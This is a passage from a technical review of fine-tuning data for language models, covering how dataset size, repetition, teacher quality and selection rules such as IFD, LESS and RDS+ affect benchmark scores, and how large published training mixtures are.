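They put the two logarithms on a common scale before fitting, so that $a$ and $b$ give the gain from a typical amount of variation in each. The gains were 4.8 points for prompts and 2.6 for answers. The fit is close ($R^2 = 0.989$), but it has three constants and only seven data points, and in the later sets both quantities often grew together. New prompts probably help more than new answers, but this fit is weak evidence of how much more.

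The evidence that extra answers help at all is cleaner. The last two sets have about the same number of prompts, but the larger has nearly twice as many answers to each. The model tuned on the larger set scored 49.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, while the model tuned on the smaller set scored 41.3%.

Some of these advantages shrink in later training. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the seventh set led the model trained on the fifth by 6.6 points after SFT, but by 1.6 after reinforcement learning. If a developer plans a long stage of reinforcement learning, a bigger SFT set may improve the final model less than it improves the SFT scores.

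Sets of equal size can also differ a great deal. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) drew 36 sets of 20,000 examples each from a pool of two million and tuned Llama-3-8B on them. They measured coverage by placing each set's examples on a map of meanings and counting the occupied squares. They estimated depth, or how much a model learns from each example, from the fall in loss per token and the number of skills the example requires. Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out examples.

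That percentage probably overstates the effect. Wu and colleagues constructed the sets to differ in exactly these two ways, and they took the held-out examples from the same pool, so a set that covered more of the pool was bound to have an advantage. Still, the results differed even though every set had the same number of examples. A scaling curve measured by adding one kind of example may not hold for another kind.

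### Repeating examples instead of adding them

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the number of examples from the number of updates. They tuned three base models on long reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written out step by step. Each update used one example, so a model could spend 51,200 updates on a single pass through 51,200 examples, on 32 passes through 1,600, or on any other combination with the same product. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. These are the average scores, in percent, for the full 51,200 updates:

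| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples and 17% after one pass through 51,200. The learning rate doesn't explain the gap, because it was the rate that worked best for the single pass. The limits of repetition vary by model. Olmo3-7B did about as well with 400 examples as with 3,200, while Qwen3-4B peaked at 6,400 and lost most of its gains at 400.

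The improvement stopped roughly when a model had memorised its training set and could predict nearly every token in it. By then its benchmark scores had risen, even though its loss on held-out examples had also risen substantially, which is normally a sign of overfitting. This is a further reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' result, which uses held-out loss to measure success.

Much of the gap comes from whether the model finishes its answer. Averaged over the tests, the single-pass Olmo model ended only 24% of its outputs with the end-of-turn token, and the model with 32 passes ended 89%. The rest ran on until they hit a limit of 30,000 tokens, usually without giving a final answer. A closer look at GPQA shows how much this matters:

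| Passes | Different examples | Finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

The single-pass model scored 13% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. When it finished an answer, it was right about as often as the other models, so most of the gain from repeated passes seems to come from learning to stop. But it may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case repetition also improved the reasoning.

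It is not clear why repetition teaches a model to end its answers, since both models saw an end-of-turn token 51,200 times, once per update. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that a model has to see the same solutions repeatedly to learn to end them, but they leave the mechanism as an open problem. If stopping is the main benefit, repetition should help less with ordinary chat answers, which are short enough that models rarely fail to end them.

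An experiment with a fixed update budget shows only whether the next update should use a new example or an old one. It doesn't show that 1,600 examples are better than 51,200 for a developer who can run 32 passes through either, because the experiment stops at 51,200 updates. Other results suggest that the larger set would do better. Liu and colleagues' models improved until the fifth or sixth pass even on their two largest sets, and the larger of those two stayed ahead throughout.

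Too much repetition can also make a model worse at other subjects. When Qi and colleagues trained for up to 32 passes through 100,000 maths examples, maths scores levelled off at around eight passes, while scores on other subjects peaked at two to four and then declined. But Kopiczko and colleagues found less loss of general knowledge after many passes through 200 examples than after one pass through a larger set with the same number of updates.

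### Strong teachers and wrong answers

More data helped only if the teacher was good enough. In a second experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write solutions to maths problems, then tuned Olmo3-7B on each collection, again varying the number of passes and the number of examples. In the runs with 16 passes, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one. In both cases, the student also got four times as many updates.

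A model's own test scores are an imperfect guide to how well it teaches other models. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build reasoning datasets. They found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scores lower on the benchmarks they were targeting.

Whether the solutions were correct mattered surprisingly little. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned Olmo3-7B either only on the larger teacher's solutions with right final answers or only on those with wrong ones. After 16 passes through 400 examples, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 37.3% for the one trained on right solutions. It also scored higher on GPQA, 29.3% against 23.4%, but about a point lower on AIME 2025.

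This doesn't show that errors are harmless, because the two groups contain different problems. A teacher tends to fail on the hard ones, so the benefit of harder problems may have cancelled the damage from wrong answers. A trace that ends in the wrong number can also contain thousands of tokens of correct reasoning. A fairer test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems.

However, other reasoning datasets give similar evidence. *s1* kept wrong solutions on purpose, and its grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking and filtering answers, and none led to a significant improvement. For reasoning traces, a correct final answer seems to be a poor measure of quality. There is less reason to expect this for short factual answers, where a wrong example contains little besides the error.

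### A thousand hard problems against a million

The strongest recent case for small datasets comes from competition maths. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. Tuning the same original model on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts set raised the score to 50.2%, while tuning it on 100,000 from NuminaMath, whose solutions are shorter, lowered it to 6.5%.

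*s1* compared training on its 1,000 examples with training on the full pool of 59,000 they were drawn from. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the small set scored 50.0%, the one trained on the full pool 53.3%, and one trained on a random 1,000 examples 36.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the small set and the full pool differ by a single problem. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the full pool. These results don't establish that the two are equally good, but training took 7 GPU-hours on the small set and 394 on the full pool.

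Scores from different groups are hard to compare at this level. Ye and colleagues report 16.5% for the untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024, while *s1* reports 26.7%. That difference is larger than the difference in scores between training on the 817 examples and training on the 114,000.

These small sets also depended on extensive earlier training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned before it was trained on the 817 examples. When Ye and colleagues used the same examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with less maths in its pretraining, it scored 10.0%. They argue that a few examples can draw out reasoning only if pretraining has supplied the knowledge, and this comparison supports them. Repetition probably helped too. Kopiczko and colleagues report that the LIMO recipe makes 15 passes through the data.

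The large sets have gone further. *s1* lists a model of similar size that DeepSeek tuned on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, though it also had a different teacher. Guha and colleagues' successive datasets show a similar rise on a 7B model:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
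| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1,000,000 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The recipe changed each time, so this is not purely an effect of size. The last step added a fifth more examples and raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points, so most of that gain must come from better questions and a better teacher. But Guha and colleagues also tuned the same 7B model on LIMO and on a later version of the *s1* set, and OpenThoughts3 did better than either. A thousand examples can improve a strong model's maths surprisingly much, but none of these studies matched the results of the best large sets with so few.

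### The shortest program that adapts a model

Those who think alignment tuning is superficial can cite the results from 817 examples, while their critics can cite scores that were still rising at 400,000. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition allows for both findings, because it measures superficiality by the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to a chosen score.

The researchers measure the size of prompts, training sets and added weights on one scale, in bits. They compress each training set with the model itself, so text that the model already predicts well takes few bits. A long answer full of stock phrases would therefore take fewer bits than a less predictable answer of the same length. In their experiments, prompts worked best at the smallest sizes, small training sets at intermediate sizes, and added weights at the largest.

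Results from all the methods form a single curve of score against program length. For Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, the 545-byte program reached 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at roughly 150 kilobytes, reached 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better. LIMA's supporters describe the steep early part of such a curve, and Raghavendra and colleagues describe the slow climb after it. The two sides disagree more about what score to aim for than about what tuning does.

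By the same measure, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After extensive SFT and further training, using more than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' account, this later training makes it easy to reach abilities that the model already had but needed many bits to use. They acknowledge that the training data included GSM8K's own practice problems, which could explain part of the effect.

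The new definition makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because it sets no maximum program length or minimum score for tuning to count as superficial. It also measures only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Ye and colleagues' 817 problems would make a fairly short program, but the team chose them from tens of millions of candidates and ran several strong reasoning models to discard the easy ones.

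## Experiments that choose a subset from a large pool

A developer who wants to pick a few hundred training examples from millions of candidates needs a selection rule. Researchers compare such rules by using each one to select the same number of examples, say 10,000, from the same pool. They then tune the same base model on each subset and compare the results. The essential control is a random subset of the same size. Large pools contain a lot of repetition, so a random subset may do as well as the whole pool. If it does, the same result from a selected subset is little evidence that the rule works.

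### Grades from another model

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, a stronger model, rate the accuracy of the answer in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and tuned LLaMA on them with Alpaca's own training script. Training the 7B model on this subset took 14 minutes instead of 80. ChatGPT had no answer key, so this rule selects examples whose answers look accurate to ChatGPT.

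On four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model both to one trained on all of Alpaca and to one trained on 9,000 random examples. ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and may share tastes, so a comparison by three human raters is better evidence. On 160 prompts they preferred the filtered 13B model 63 times and the full-data model 33 times, with 64 ties, but they didn't compare it with the random control. Benchmark scores for the 7B models differed less:

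| Benchmark | Random 9,000 | Filtered 9,000 | All 52,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

The model trained on the filtered set scored higher than the one trained on the random set on all four benchmarks, though the 0.6-point gap on HumanEval amounts to just one of its 164 problems. Quantity still mattered within the filtered set, since models trained on a random 3,000 or 6,000 of its 9,229 examples did worse than the model trained on all of them.

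The filter also removed a disproportionate share of the coding examples. It kept 85 of 718, whereas a random subset of the same size would have included about 127. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage over the full-data model on coding prompts, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance.

### The IFD loss ratio

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, avoided outside graders. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares a model's average loss per token on an answer $A$ with and without the prompt $Q$:

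$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

Suppose the loss on an answer is 2.0 without the prompt. If the prompt is "Correct the spelling in this sentence", followed by the sentence, the model can copy most of the answer, and the loss might fall to 0.2, a ratio of 0.1. If the prompt is "Write a story", the loss might fall only to 1.9, a ratio of 0.95. Li and colleagues keep the examples with high ratios, where the prompt helps the model least, because they regard these as the hardest instructions to follow. They discard examples with a ratio above 1, where the prompt made the answer harder to predict, because they take this as a sign that the prompt and answer don't match.

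To calculate the ratios, they used a model briefly trained on 1,000 varied examples. They then tuned LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred this model 49 times and the model trained on all of Alpaca 26 times. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with Davinci-003's, the win rate was 34.7% for the 5% model and 26.5% for the full-data model. The 5% model scored lower on MMLU, however, at 36.5 against 41.7. ChatGPT judged models trained on random subsets of 5% to 15% to be worse than the full-data model.

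Li and colleagues also counted the most common requests in the top and bottom 5% of Alpaca by IFD score. In the top 5%, these included "write story" (119 times) and "generate story" (98). In the bottom 5%, they were "rewrite sentence" (155) and "edit sentence" (89). They conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler reading is that it measures how open-ended a task is, since a mediocre story scores higher than a perfect correction of a sentence.

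### Resemblance to a target task

Two other methods, LESS and RDS+, start from a handful of examples of the developer's target task. They score each example in the pool for that task, so the same example can score differently for another task.

LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, introduced, estimates how much training on one example would reduce the loss on another. It uses gradients, which give the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. For a training example $z$, a target example $z'$, weights $\theta$ and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of the simplest kind of training changes the loss on the target example by about

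$$\ell(z'; \theta^{t+1}) - \ell(z'; \theta^{t}) \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta^{t}) \cdot \nabla \ell(z'; \theta^{t})$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the loss on the target falls. LESS selects the examples with the largest predicted fall.

Averaging over many tokens tends to make the gradients of long answers small, so the raw product favours short answers, and selecting by it gave markedly worse models. The researchers therefore compare only the gradients' directions. They also adapt the formula to Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use. They first train the model on a random 5% of the pool to get realistic gradients, and they compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to save memory.

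LESS started with a pool of about 270,000 examples and kept the top 5% for each target. A model trained on this 5% often did better than one trained on the whole pool. LESS had few examples of each target to work from, with only one per language for TydiQA, a reading test in nine languages.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method, RDS+. It runs each example through a model and takes the last layer's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. It averages these into one list per example, weighting token $i$ in proportion to $i$ because later states can reflect more of the text. It then cycles through the target examples, each time selecting the example still in the pool whose list is most similar to the target example's.

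### Comparisons with random choice

The early tests mostly used pools of one or two hundred thousand examples or fewer. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tried six rules on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. Each rule chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers repeated the random draw five times. Besides LESS and IFD, they tested SelectIT, which uses models' own ratings and their confidence in them, and a rule that takes the examples with the highest loss. DiverseEvol and ZIP aim for variety instead. These are average scores over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following:

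| Choice | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random (range of five) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
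| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

A rule no better or worse than chance would beat all five random runs one time in six, or about four times in these 24 results, and would lose to all five equally often. The rules beat all five random runs 5 times and lost to all five 10 times, so they offered no visible advantage, and some did harm. The whole pool did best in three of the four columns and tied with ZIP in the other, so the extra data still helped.

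The researchers also compared each rule with the random runs using a Mann-Whitney U test. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test adds little evidence, because it seems to have pooled scores from different benchmarks. The same model can score 33 on one benchmark and 82 on another, and with that much variation only a very large improvement would have been significant.

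The comparison is also unfair to LESS. Xia, Yu and colleagues used 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target, so LESS was selecting examples to help with the pool in general, which a random sample already represents well.

They conclude that variety matters more than quality. As evidence, they sorted OpenHermes into clusters and let four of the rules choose the best examples within each cluster. This helped in six of eight cases, and the highest-loss rule gained almost five points with Llama3. But none of the clustered versions reached the average of the random runs. Spreading the choice across clusters also makes it more like a random draw, and that alone may explain the improvement. They had better results with Llama3 when they chose the longest examples in each cluster, but that rule raises separate questions about length.

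Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found similar instability in smaller pools. They tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, varying the pool, the budget and the selection rule, with three random draws for comparison. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, only DEITA, which combines a trained grader with a check that avoids similar examples, consistently beat random choice. With Dolly as the pool, IFD was the best rule for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000.

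The results also varied by benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which answer follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on any subset.

Diddee and Ippolito also estimated the price of selection, in US dollars, against the price of training on the whole pool:

| Pool | ChatGPT grades | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
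| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evol (196,000) | 50 | 427 | 130 | 216 |
| Flan sample (88,000) | 21 | 188 | 57 | 29 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 13 | 111 | 34 | 16 |
| Dolly (15,000) | 4 | 32 | 10 | 5 |

IFD cost more than training on everything in all four cases, and DEITA did in three. A developer can reuse the scores for several training runs, but for a single run these two rules save money only when the pool is large, if at all. The costs rise quickly with pool size. Xia, Yu and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight GPUs for DiverseEvol, and gave up on another method that would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

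As a control, Diddee and Ippolito drew "strict random" subsets only from examples that none of the rules had selected. In most tests these did worse than everything else, which suggests that the rules do select useful examples. An ordinary random draw evidently includes enough of them too.

### Pools of up to 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They rebuilt the pool behind Tülu 2, an openly documented assistant, by collecting its source datasets in full, which gave 5.8 million examples. First they chose 10,000 examples separately for each of seven tests, either from the whole pool or from a sample of 200,000, and tuned Llama-2-7B on each choice. They tried two kinds of random choice: a plain draw from the pool and a balanced one that takes equal numbers from each source where it can. They also tested similarity as measured by two ready-made text-embedding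 models, GTR and NV-Embed. The averages over the seven tests were:

| Choice | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Plain random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

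Apart from random choice, the researchers tried six selection rules on both pools, and four did worse with the larger one. The drops of about a point could be noise, since most figures come from a single run, but IFD dropped by 2.9 points and the highest-loss rule by 3.8. The larger pool should help in principle, because it contains everything in the smaller one, but it also makes the selection more extreme. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.2% of the large one. If a high loss sometimes means a hard example and sometimes a garbled one, the examples with the highest loss may be mostly garbled.

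Ivison and colleagues didn't run LESS on the large pool because of the compute it requires. They estimate that it computes gradients for the whole pool three times, which takes about as much compute as three training passes. Training on the whole pool takes two passes in their set-up, so selecting data with LESS would have taken about 50% more compute than training on everything.

They then chose a single set of 326,000 examples to serve all seven tests, the same number as in Tülu 2's own mixture, which people had put together:

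| Test | RDS+ | Tülu 2 mixture | Balanced random | IFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 50.2 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| GSM8K | 35.2 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| BBH | 44.7 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| TydiQA | 56.3 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| HumanEval | 35.1 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| SQuAD | 89.0 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 17.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 45.6 | 54.4 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| Average | 50.9 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 35.7 |

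RDS+ has the best average of the four, but more than half of its lead over balanced random choice comes from the maths problems in GSM8K. It also had the advantage of sample questions from the same sources as the tests, which IFD and random choice did not have.

RDS+ beat balanced random choice at every budget tested. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it averaged 50.8 (50.9 in the table above), against 50.9 for training on all 5.8 million. With more than a million examples, it beat training on the whole pool. The pool's make-up may explain part of this result, because about 94% of the examples come from Open Orca and Flan, so training on everything mostly means training on those two collections. Selecting examples to match seven different tests corrects the proportions as well as discarding poor examples.

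The saving also depends on how many examples are selected. RDS+ took 87 GPU-hours to process the pool for Tülu 3, a later assistant, while training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on one GPU. Ivison and colleagues found that, with selection included, RDS+ used computing power better than random choice only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. A smaller model can do the selecting with less computing power. Over eight trained models, selection with the 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 led to an average score of 61.9, against 63.0 with Llama-2-7B.

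RDS+ doesn't always perform best. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with LESS on subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples, with both methods selecting data for each target example in turn. With Llama-2-7B and a sample of the Tülu 2 pool, LESS did best on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one. When the pool was Dolci Instruct, RDS+ matched or beat LESS. Random selection often did worse with small subsets but caught up as they grew.

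They also tested whether closeness to the target predicts results. They sorted the pool into ten groups by distance from the target and trained on 500 examples from each. When LESS measured the distance, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ the relation was weak, and for BBH the farthest group sometimes gave the lowest loss. A lower loss didn't reliably bring a better test score. Training on the nearest group as measured by an ordinary text-embedding model gave better scores than training on the nearest group under LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Similarity to a target is evidently useful, but nobody has found a measure of it that works best across pools and tasks.

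### The same subset, best and worst

The IFD results in the table of 326,000-example sets show that judgments of data quality can depend heavily on the test. On AlpacaEval, the IFD set scored 57.4, above both balanced random choice, at 43.2, and Tülu 2's hand-assembled mixture. On SQuAD, where a model reads an article and answers a question about it, the IFD set scored 17.0, while balanced random choice scored 87.9.

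The formula for IFD may explain this. In a reading exercise, the prompt contains the answer, so seeing the prompt makes the answer far easier to predict. The ratio is therefore low, and IFD rejects the example however accurate the answer is. The next largest deficit against balanced random choice is 11 points, on TydiQA, where the answer is also in a passage.

Wordiness probably contributed too. SQuAD's score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "1969", a correct 20-word sentence that includes the year scores about 10 out of 100, because only one of its words matches. Ivison and colleagues noticed this problem in pilot runs and added three worked examples to the prompt to show the format, but the model trained on the IFD set still scored 17.0. AlpacaEval doesn't penalize full sentences, and the version they used doesn't adjust for length.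 They attribute IFD's good result there to the fact that it favors data from GPT models, which tends to raise AlpacaEval scores.

IFD's average is 11.8 points below that of balanced random choice, and SQuAD alone accounts for about 10 of those points. Over the other six tests, the gap is about 2 points. Including SQuAD, a reading test, therefore makes IFD look very poor rather than mediocre, while someone who ran only AlpacaEval would have thought it excellent.

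### Properties that predict results across models

The experiments so far compare rules for choosing examples from a pool. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) instead compared whole datasets in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. In more than 1,000 successful training runs, they tuned 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on samples from ten datasets, usually 1,000 examples from each. They then looked for properties of the data that predicted gains on 12 benchmarks.

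Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was the best predictor of the gains. Datasets that the base model could already predict fairly well usually improved it more. Average length was only modestly related to the gains. Similarity between the wording of a dataset and that of a benchmark was almost unrelated to them, with a correlation of 0.11 that was not statistically significant.

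This fits the poor record of rules that pick the examples with the highest loss. It doesn't show that a developer should pick those with the lowest, because the ten datasets differ in many ways. Three of them were parts of Flan, whose answers are mostly short, and training on these lowered scores on most benchmarks. Base models may assign low probability to such short answers, in which case perplexity could partly reflect answer format.

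Harada and colleagues used a cruder measure of similarity than LESS and RDS+, which may explain why their result for similarity was weak. They compared texts with BERTScore, which rates similarity in meaning from the words used, so a maths problem about trains can score as more similar to a travel question than to another maths problem. Their results still show a good deal of fit between data and task. The maths datasets raised maths scores most, the coding datasets helped with coding, and Flan clearly improved only one benchmark, Natural Questions, which is among its sources.

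They also found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000 in the three models where they tried both. They tested on general benchmarks, most of which don't resemble any one dataset, so adding examples could still steadily improve performance on the task those examples teach. Training on 1,000 examples from LIMA worked no better than training on 1,000 from Alpaca or UltraChat, another synthetic dataset. On these tests, careful selection by people gave no visible advantage over a random sample of model-written answers.

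### Quality as fit to a purpose

Some examples are bad for almost any purpose, such as those whose answer has nothing to do with the prompt. Beyond that, the rules mostly disagree because they favour data for different uses. Ivison and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from changing the target and nothing else. They used RDS+ to choose 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool, once to match samples from all seven tests and once to match Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each:

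| Choice from the Tülu 3 pool | TydiQA | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDS+, matching the tests | 72.1 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, matching Arena Hard | 49.4 | 66.3 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Balanced random | 68.8 | 87.4 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

With the same Tülu 3 pool, selection rule and budget, matching hard chat prompts produced the best model for chat and the worst for reading. The same target had worked well on average with the Tülu 2 pool, scoring 50.4. The researchers therefore suggested that a good target can generalise to unseen tasks, but the Tülu 3 result shows that it may not.

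This makes selection most useful to a developer who has a specific task and some examples of it. For a general assistant, the obvious target is a sample of what users ask. When Ivison and colleagues selected data from the Tülu 2 pool to match real conversations from WildChat, the resulting model averaged 47.8 on their seven tests, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection. Those tests may be a poor measure of what the WildChat users wanted, in which case a developer would need a better test before trying to choose better data.

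## How much data released models use

Published SFT mixtures have mostly grown, from a few hundred thousand examples in 2023 to several million in 2026. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), give counts for each source in their mixtures. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of SmolTalk, which Hugging Face made for its small model SmolLM2. Among the newest recipes, *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a very small model that runs on personal devices, and *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one for a model that can answer with or without written reasoning.

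| Mixture | Year | Examples | Source of the answers | Experiment described below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | about 326,000 | Existing collections, including Flan and Open Assistant | Comparison with Tülu 3 |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | People, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models | Smaller samples; removing sources |
| SmolTalk | 2025 | 1,043,917 | Mostly models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Comparison with Tülu 3 and TuluTalk |
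| Dolci Think (Olmo 3 7B) | 2025 | 2,268,468 | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | More imitation after SFT |
| Dolci Instruct (Olmo 3) | 2025 | 2,152,112 | GPT-4.1 and other models | Adding sources |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 2026 | about 3.16 million | Open datasets, plus 116,600 targeted synthetic examples | None |
| Turing LLM | 2026 | about 5.27 million | Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for about half | None |

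*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) mentions a much larger open collection, NVIDIA's mixture of more than 40 million examples for Llama-Nemotron, but that figure covers all of post-training.

The data is less varied than the counts suggest. For several sources, Ai2 kept up to 16 answers to the same prompt, and these sources supply 62% of Dolci Think, the Olmo 3 Think dataset. Its 753,000 maths examples from OpenThoughts3 cover only about 47,000 problems. A model can also be trained on more examples than its own dataset contains. Ai2 starts SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think model, so the 7B version is trained on both SFT sets, a total of 4.4 million examples, before preference tuning.

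A developer who trains on two million examples has shown that two million can work, but usually hasn't tried the same recipe with one million. Successive recipes also change many things at once. With 8B Llama 3 models, SFT on Tülu 3's mixture gave an average score of 60.1, against 48.3 for Tülu 2's, which is about a third of the size. But Ai2 had also added new sources, dropped weaker ones and replaced some answers with GPT-4o's. IFEval rose from 42.3 to 72.8 and the safety average from 70.7 to 93.1, while MMLU hardly moved (61.8 to 62.1), so the gains came mainly in skills that Ai2 had targeted. A released mixture also isn't necessarily the best one of its size, since using RDS+ to select from Tülu 2's sources produced a better set than Tülu 2's own.

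Developers also publish few of their failed versions. Companies with closed models disclose little, and Djuhera and colleagues note that most post-training datasets are proprietary. The table therefore covers only developers who chose to be open, and their habits may differ from those of the largest companies.

### Reasons for large mixtures

A general assistant needs examples of many different tasks. MNN-Pocket's developers sort their data into 1,511 fine-grained categories, so a dataset the size of LIMA's could not include even one example of each. But covering many tasks doesn't in itself require millions of examples. Thirty dialogues were enough to fix most of LIMA's failures in conversation, and 30 examples in each of 1,511 categories would come to about 45,000.

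Maths, science and code account for much of the rest. Maths and code make up 51% of Tülu 3 and at least 51% of Turing LLM's mixture, while maths, code and science make up 72% of Dolci Think. In scaling experiments, scores in these subjects kept rising well past the first thousand examples. Ordinary chat is a much smaller part, though still far larger than LIMA. Tülu 3 has 100,000 conversations from WildChat alone.

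Tool use requires a different kind of example, which shows the model's calls to a tool, the results, and what the model does next. Dolci Instruct has about 228,000 of these. In most of them, models such as GPT-5 generated the user's request, the assistant's messages and the simulated tool replies. These simulations cover about 42,600 functions, while the roughly 29,000 examples made with real tools cover only 11. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which uses a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed attempts tend to go wrong, then adds similar cases with corrected actions.

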